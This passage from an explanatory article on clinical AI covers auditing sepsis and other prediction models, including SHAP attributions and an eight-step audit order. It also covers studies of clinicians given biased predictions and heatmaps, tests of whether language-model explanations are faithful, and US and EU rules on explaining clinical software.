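| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, where the old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its performance still varied considerably between sites, even though each had adapted it to local patients. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think sepsis that begins before or soon after arrival is easier to predict, and the two sites with the highest AUCs also had the most cases that began in the emergency department.

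The model in the last row of the table is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour. At Michigan, nearly a third of patients with sepsis had no usable score before they developed it, and the AUC does not reflect this.

To check whether the model was just following the doctors, Wong and colleagues repeated the test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This test addresses the concern about antibiotics more directly than an attribution could.

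They also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group. However, their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so if doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the missed cases count as patients without sepsis and the audit can't detect the problem.

Good results in a large and varied population don't guarantee good results elsewhere either. Grout and colleagues trained a diabetes model on records from the United States outside Maryland. Its AUC was 0.92 there and 0.83 in Maryland, where records were shorter, with an average of 287 entries instead of 521, and new diabetes was about twice as common.

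Attributions can help an auditor predict or explain such a drop by showing which columns depend on local habits. In the earlier lactate example, a normal result of 1.8 added 0.74 to the log-odds compared with no test. If another hospital tests everyone on arrival, that routine alone would raise the predicted risk of a patient with this result from 10% to 19%. The auditor could have foreseen this from separate attributions for the order and the value. Measuring calibration at the new hospital would reveal the error even if nobody had suspected lactate.

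Researchers sometimes publish attributions without reporting calibration, a basic check. In *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found three studies that directly predicted gangrenous cholecystitis, a severe inflammation of the gallbladder. Two used SHAP, but none reported calibration.

### An order for the audit

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, propose a sequence of evaluation steps for cancer models. Developers first use past records to test fairness and whether the explanations are faithful and stable. They then run a small pilot with doctors, validate the model at several centres and monitor it continuously. The paper is an opinion piece, and the sequence has not been tested. The sequence also lets doctors use a model before other hospitals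 have validated it, and has no separate step for leakage. The order below starts with timing and performance, and uses attributions to decide what to investigate further.

1. **Define the prediction.** Write down which patients the model is for, when it makes its prediction and what staff will do at which score.
2. **Check the timing.** Rebuild the records as they stood at that moment, and remove any information that staff entered later. Apply the same time limits to patients with and without the outcome.
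3. **Measure performance.** Use patients from a later period than the training data. Report the AUC, calibration, missed cases and false alarms, and repeat the test with only those predictions that came before treatment.
4. **Compare groups.** Calculate the same results by age, sex, ethnicity and other relevant characteristics, with confidence intervals. Check whether doctors may have missed the outcome more often in some groups.
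5. **Compute attributions.** State the method and the baseline. Yang and Liu recommend repeating the calculation on resampled data, since SHAP values can vary widely when the outcome is rare. Ask clinicians which high-ranked columns would be unavailable in practice, reflect local habits or make no medical sense.
6. **Test each suspicion.** Inspect the original records, query the model with realistic changes or retrain it without the column. Also test columns that would be harmful if the model used them, even if their attributions are low.
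7. **Run the model silently.** Calculate scores for current patients at the hospital that plans to use it, without showing them to staff. Compare the scores with the outcomes, then choose the alert score for that hospital.
8. **Keep measuring.** Repeat the tests at regular intervals and whenever the model, the coding system or the laboratory's routine changes. If performance drops, compare the new attributions with those from the first audit to find columns that may have caused it.

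## What clinicians do with explanations, and what regulators require

An auditor can spend weeks querying a model and comparing its scores with outcomes, but a doctor at the bedside has only one patient's predicted risk and perhaps a chart of the features behind it. Developers add such charts partly in the hope that doctors will notice when a prediction is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians faulty predictions with and without explanations.

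### Biased models and chest X-rays

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) reports a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

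Participants first saw two cases without a model. They then saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. For these six cases, 226 participants also saw heatmaps and 231 saw only the predictions.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that rated heart failure as likely whenever the patient was overweight. The heatmaps showed that something was wrong by highlighting bones, which lose density with age, in the first case and body fat in the second.

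Without a model, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions reduced accuracy to 61.7%. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped. Even a gain of 7.2 points would recover less than two thirds of the loss.

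This is discouraging because the faults were severe and the heatmaps pointed to them. But a heatmap shows only a location. To spot the first fault, a doctor had to notice the highlighted bones, realize that bones reveal age, and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of infection in the lungs.

An attribution for a table would list "age: 84", which is easier to read. It might also be harder to question, because old age does raise the risk of pneumonia. The study used only image explanations, so it doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

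A smaller study of brain scans also found little benefit from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans without a model, with its prediction, and with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% without the model, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

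### Advice based on patient records

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for four sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. A model called the AI Clinician used the patients' structured data to recommend doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements and estimates which of 25 treatments gives each group the best chance of survival.

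The clinicians treated the first patient without the model. For the second, they saw its recommendation in words. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of five variables, and for the fourth, a chart ranking five possible treatments.

Clinicians rated the model's usefulness 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the recommendation alone. They also rated the model's effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Some of these increases may reflect growing familiarity with the program, because everyone saw the four versions in the same order.

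The chart had no clear effect on what the clinicians did. Those who saw the recommendation chose the recommended combination of treatments about 42% of the time, with or without a chart, compared with 33% for those who hadn't seen it. Each version had 24 decisions, so the difference is about ten decisions against eight.

The study can't show whether the model or its explanations improved decisions, because nobody knows which treatment would have been best. The researchers chose cases in which the model's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done for similar patients. Without the model, 63% of decisions matched the choice made by most of the senior doctors, compared with 50% with it. This difference was not statistically significant. Of the 36 decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the model's recommendation.

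The clinicians thought aloud as they worked, which helps explain these numbers. Seven never let the model influence a decision, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. Three followed its advice either completely or not at all. The other twelve often accepted one part, for example giving the fluid but holding back the vasopressor until they saw how the patient responded. A simple count of agreements misses this partial acceptance.

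Another problem was that the SHAP chart explained why a patient belonged to a particular group, but not why the model recommended a treatment for that group. Sivaraman and colleagues produced the chart by training XGBoost to recognize each group and then applying SHAP to XGBoost. They report that this combination gave simpler and more clinically sensible explanations than the alternatives, which is an argument from plausibility. One clinician asked why a low blood urea should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, which the chart couldn't have explained, and ended up rejecting the advice.

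To test whether doctors reject bad advice, researchers need cases in which experts agree the advice is bad. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), a team that included three doctors designed six simulated sepsis cases with safe or unsafe recommendations. Doctors in a pilot agreed with the safety ratings 93% of the time. In the experiment, physicians reviewed the data and examined a mannequin before prescribing.

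*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) also used six simulated patients. Physicians prescribed fluid and vasopressors, then saw the model's recommendation and could revise their doses. They revised them in 105 of 228 trials (46%), so the advice influenced them. Their first prescriptions varied widely even though they had the same information. Physicians whose first dose was further from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice.

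In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), eight clinicians used the records of 40 patients to choose insulin doses without a model, with a recommended dose, and with both a recommended dose and an explanation. This design can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Accuracy, measured against an expert panel's doses, improved only slightly and not significantly. With eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

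### Trust, acceptance and correct decisions

An explanation can make doctors trust a model more, or follow its advice more often, without helping them recognize its mistakes. Suppose a model gives good advice for 80 of 100 patients and bad advice for 20. Doctors accept 70% of the good advice and 70% of the bad, and make the opposite decision when they reject it. They decide correctly for 62 patients, accepting good advice for 56 and rejecting bad advice for 6.

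Suppose an explanation persuades the doctors to accept 90% of all advice. Correct decisions rise to 74, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad, and they follow bad advice for 18 patients instead of 14.

A study that includes only correct advice will therefore make any persuasive explanation look useful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct diagnostic advice, so its results can't show how the explanations would affect decisions when a model is wrong, as its researchers acknowledge.

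Other studies measure only clinicians' opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP values, each covering a single heartbeat. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The researchers describe the survey as early expert feedback, not clinical validation. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) reports good ratings for SHAP charts from five clinicians, but warns against treating the ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

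Interviews give some idea of what clinicians base such ratings on. Many of the heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) liked SHAP charts that matched their clinical experience. One said the top feature, a blood marker of heart failure, was what they would have guessed at first glance. This match makes the chart plausible, but a doctor who expects a feature to matter is unlikely to check whether the model used it.

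Another clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was, although a short explanation usually cleared up such confusion. Participants also wanted the chart to show normal ranges, which would help them judge the patient's values, but the display should state the baseline too.

More persuasive explanations can also do harm. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and people without medical training judged images with a model's help. In some situations, adding explanations appeared to do more harm than good.

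### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of attributions into a paragraph that a doctor can read quickly, but it can also write a convincing paragraph without any information about how the prediction model works.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, tested this on a small public sample of eICU. They trained XGBoost to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of intensive care data, and it reached an AUC of 0.855. A small language model then wrote an explanation using a patient's data and predicted risk, but was given no attributions. In a second version, the same language model worked in four steps: it interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, considered possible causes and wrote a summary.

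The researchers generated explanations for 38 patients. They could compare 14 of the explanations with the three features that had the largest SHAP values for the same patient. The overlap score is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if an explanation names three features and one is in the SHAP list, the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

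| | Single step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with top SHAP features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Direction agrees with predicted risk | 93% | 79% |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

In half of the cases, the single-step explanation shared no feature with the SHAP list. The four-step version referred to guidelines much more often and scored slightly higher for plausibility, but overlapped even less with the SHAP list. With only 14 patients, the difference in overlap could be due to chance. The scores were automated, and no clinicians rated the texts.

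A larger language model would probably write better explanations, but it still couldn't infer from the patient's values and predicted risk which columns XGBoost used. It could only name the values that a doctor would find worrying.

Missing data make this more misleading. Lactate was missing for 81.5% of test patients, and mean arterial pressure for 84.7% after the researchers removed implausible values. Zhu and colleagues warn that a language model may sound more certain than such records justify. They recommend checking its text against attributions, although SHAP values are an imperfect standard of faithfulness.

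Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested written explanations against the prediction model. The same language model that wrote the explanations read each one and derived five predictions from it, such as "raising this patient's body mass index will raise the predicted risk". The researchers then changed the value, ran the prediction model and checked whether the predicted risk moved in the expected direction. Random explanations should score about 0.5.

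They applied this test to gradient-boosted models that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. They then retrained each model without its most important feature, such as glucose for diabetes or the number of earlier crimes for reoffending. A language model that relied on general knowledge would still treat these features as important.

| Explanation written by | Diabetes, original | Diabetes, no glucose | Reoffending, original | Reoffending, no earlier crimes |
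|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Language model with explanation tools | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| The same, with each claim tested | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the language model had no access to the prediction model. When the main feature was removed, its score for reoffending fell to about chance (the paper's text gives 0.54 instead of the table's 0.44), while its score for diabetes rose to match that of the version that tested every claim. It may have done well on diabetes because general medical knowledge about the remaining columns, such as body mass index and age, was enough to predict the direction of most changes.

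The score doesn't measure whether an explanation still mentions glucose, so an explanation that wrongly attributes the prediction to glucose could score well if its other claims were right. A change that hardly affects the prediction also gets half credit. Someone auditing written explanations could add a simpler check by searching the text for columns that the model no longer has.

FAX, the method in the last row of the table, splits a draft explanation into separate claims, then tests each one by changing the relevant inputs and running the prediction model. It removes or rewrites the claims that fail. In a computer game where general knowledge was less useful, FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.17 for the same system without testing and revision. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without testing it gave 0.18. Explanations from all three versions scored at least 0.96 for fluency,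 so a reader could not have identified the better ones by their style.

Testing claims this way seems promising for hospitals, but the evaluation involved no people. Like deletion tests, a medical version would need to change the records in realistic ways.

### What the rules require

The main American and European rules on clinical software mostly require information about the software as a whole, so that doctors can decide how to use it. None specifically requires evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

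In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images. A model that analyses X-rays therefore can't qualify, however good its heatmaps are, but a model that uses tabular patient data might.

Another condition is that doctors must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. It recommends providing a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation, and telling doctors about missing or unexpected values in the patient's record.

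These recommendations would help a doctor who sees a reassuring lactate value that the software has filled in. But a developer could accurately describe an XGBoost model, its training data and its AUC and still display a misleading attribution. The guidance also recognizes that doctors have little time to review a recommendation in an emergency, so a model for patients in intensive care could fail this condition and count as a device. The FDA would then assess the model's safety and effectiveness, but it has no general requirement that devices explain each prediction.

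A separate American rule, HTI-1, published in January 2024, requires developers of certified health record software to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply. These include its intended use, its inputs, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed in testing. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements in another rule, HTI-5. Hospitals that rely on the information should check whether the repeal has taken effect. The 31 items describe a model in general and don't include a test of the attributions it displays for individual patients.

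The European Union's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and any features that help explain its output. The Act does not prescribe an explanation method or a way of testing one.

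Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that adding a heatmap is not enough to achieve this.

An amendment gave developers more time to comply with the Act's high-risk requirements. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

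Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency patient triage, but not to medical devices in general. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could do this without showing how the model computed the patient's score.

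European data protection law gives patients another, limited way to seek an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a doctor usually makes the final decision about treatment. This human oversight protects patients, but it may also weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

Professional guidelines could go further than the law. TRIPOD+AI sets out what researchers should report about a prediction model, and PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge its risk of bias. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) notes that both focus on sound methods and complete reporting rather than on how to check explanations. It proposes repeating SHAP calculations on 1,000 resampled datasets and rejecting models whose most important features change too much. It also proposes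 rejecting models that depend mainly on features without a plausible medical mechanism.

Neither check shows that an attribution is faithful to the model. If a model relies on whether doctors ordered a lactate test, a faithful attribution would probably make the model fail the plausibility check. An unfaithful attribution that consistently listed "high lactate" could let the model pass both checks with its fault undetected.
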